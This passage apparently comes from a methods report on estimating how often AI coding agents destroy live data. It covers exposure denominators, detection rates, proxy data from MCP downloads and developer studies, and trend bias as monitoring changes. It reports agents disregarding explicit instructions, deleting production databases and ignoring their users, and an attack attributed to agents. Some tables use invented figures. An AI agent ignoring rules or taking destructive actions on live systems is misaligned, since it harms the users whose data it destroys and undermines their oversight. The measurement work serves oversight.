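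The class counts acts regardless of intent, so it includes case D. Wang, Alam and colleagues separate "instruction disregard", in which an agent breaks an explicit rule, from "wrong target", in which it acts on the wrong database, file or recipient. They assign each incident the cause closest to the agent's decision, and count 8 incidents of disregard and 25 of wrong targets among the 199 in their pool. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but a numerator that included only disregard would depend on the coder's theory of why the agent failed. Recording the cause in a separate field avoids this.

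### Calculating the rate

Suppose a developer handles 2 million coding sessions in a month (all figures here are invented). In 40,000 of them, the agent could write to protected live data. The software flags 300 sessions, and reviewers confirm that 12 meet the definition. To test the detection method, the developer plants 200 varied cases of destroyed data in the logs. The software and reviewers find 160, or 80%.

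**rate = 12 / (0.80 × 40,000) = 3.75 per 10,000 sessions**

The 95% confidence interval for a count of 12 runs from about 6.2 to 21, which gives a rate of about 1.9 to 6.6 per 10,000. The interval for the rate should be slightly wider, because the 80% is an estimate. It could be much too narrow if the events are related, for instance if one customer's faulty test setup caused five of them.

If three of the 12 events resemble case C and a stricter coder rejects them, the rate falls to 2.8 per 10,000. The developer should publish both figures, although chance adds more uncertainty here than the borderline cases do.

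Dividing by all 2 million sessions would give a rate of 7.5 per million, which is 50 times lower, because the agent had no such opportunity in most of them.

### Public data on exposure

No public source gives the number of sessions in which an agent could write to live data. The closest ones each measure something else.

In *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 tools available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads for tools that change something, rather than read or analyze it, rose from 27% to 65%. This is good evidence that agents are gaining opportunities to do damage.

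The study's data can't serve as a denominator, though. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers have download data, and downloads count installations, each of which might be used a thousand times or never. Stein had to assume that each installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it. The data also exclude private copies, many tools that run remotely, and anything an agent does without MCP, such as a coding agent deleting a database with a command line and a password.

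Using downloads as exposure could also produce a very misleading trend. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* reports that downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million in about a year, a 175-fold increase. In the catalog by Wang, Alam and colleagues, eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, which is about a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. Dividing the sevenfold increase by the 175-fold increase suggests that incidents per use fell by 96%. If actual use only quadrupled, incidents per use rose by nearly 80%. Neither result is a finding about agents, because the two periods don't match, but the choice of proxy alone could move the class from "escalating" to "mitigating".

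Developers have better data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models, and classified 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into sessions or distinguish real work from tests. Agents that make many calls are also overrepresented, so the share of sessions with an irreversible action may differ from 0.8%.

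Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classifies about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by type of work. "Operating software", which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% of sessions in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026. Agents probably have access to live data more often in this kind of work, so destructive acts per session could have risen even if the agents were no more careless. The report doesn't give the total number of sessions, doesn't record whether the agent had write access, and leaves out sessions that run without a user present, where nobody can stop a deletion.

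A developer could fill much of this gap by recording, at the start of each session, every system the agent could change, including those the user didn't mean to give it access to. In the case of the temporary tables, for example, the developers' ordinary work environments contained passwords for production systems. Matias and Zhang point out that incidents are harder for developers to observe when their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Ordinary use of these models is also harder for their developers to observe, so the companies that deploy the agents would have to keep the records.

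### Trends when detection is changing

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers because stable biases cancel out, provided that the measurement protocol stays fixed. In terms of the four-factor identity, the condition is about the shares of events detected and reported:

**observed trend = true trend × (share recorded in period 2 / share recorded in period 1)**

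The last term is 1 if the share is stable. If the share doubles, the true rate could fall by almost half while the observed rate still rises.

The condition is hard to meet for agents in 2026. Anthropic's September scan covered over 3,000 times as many transcripts as its July review. Public reporting may be changing just as fast. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collects reports of AI systems that escaped their users' control, lied or ignored instructions. The Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

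Agents may have misbehaved more in July, but July was also when OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. According to Eastern Eye (2026), the observatory relies on posts on X, mostly by software developers. It can count an incident only if someone notices it, recognizes that it matters and posts about it. News of a major attack could make all three more likely, and the monthly count can't separate this effect from a change in the agents' behavior.

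Keeping the analyst's method fixed doesn't solve the problem. Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored all the posts they collected with the same rubric and found that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while negative posts about AI in general rose only 1.3-fold. That makes general hostility to AI an unlikely explanation. But a post had to score at least 5 out of 9 to count as an incident, which required clear evidence such as a screenshot, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. If users learned to include better screenshots, many posts that would once have scored 4 could have counted as incidents.

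Growing use probably also explains part of the rise. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, within the study period.

An invented example for the class of destroyed data shows how changing detection can reverse a trend.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed sessions | 200,000 | 400,000 | +100% |
| Confirmed events | 40 | 120 | +200% |
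| Confirmed events per 10,000 sessions | 2.0 | 3.0 | +50% |
| Share detected | 40% | 80% | +100% |
| Estimated events per 10,000 sessions | 5.0 | 3.75 | −25% |

Accounting for the detection figures changes the class's label from "escalating" to "mitigating". If the developer knew only that detection had improved by a factor of between one and four, the change in the true rate could range from a 50% rise to a 62% fall, and the right answer would be to abstain.

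SORT's uncertainty factors don't handle changes in detection well by themselves, because they spread the error equally in both directions around the estimate. If detection has clearly improved, the error has a known direction. An analyst should estimate the change in detection separately, divide the observed trend by it, and add the uncertainty in that estimate to the simulation.

Developers who keep their logs can do better by running the current detection method on both years' sessions, so that an improved monitor finds more events in the old logs too. They should also plant test cases in both sets, because the same monitor may catch a smaller share of a newer model's misbehavior.
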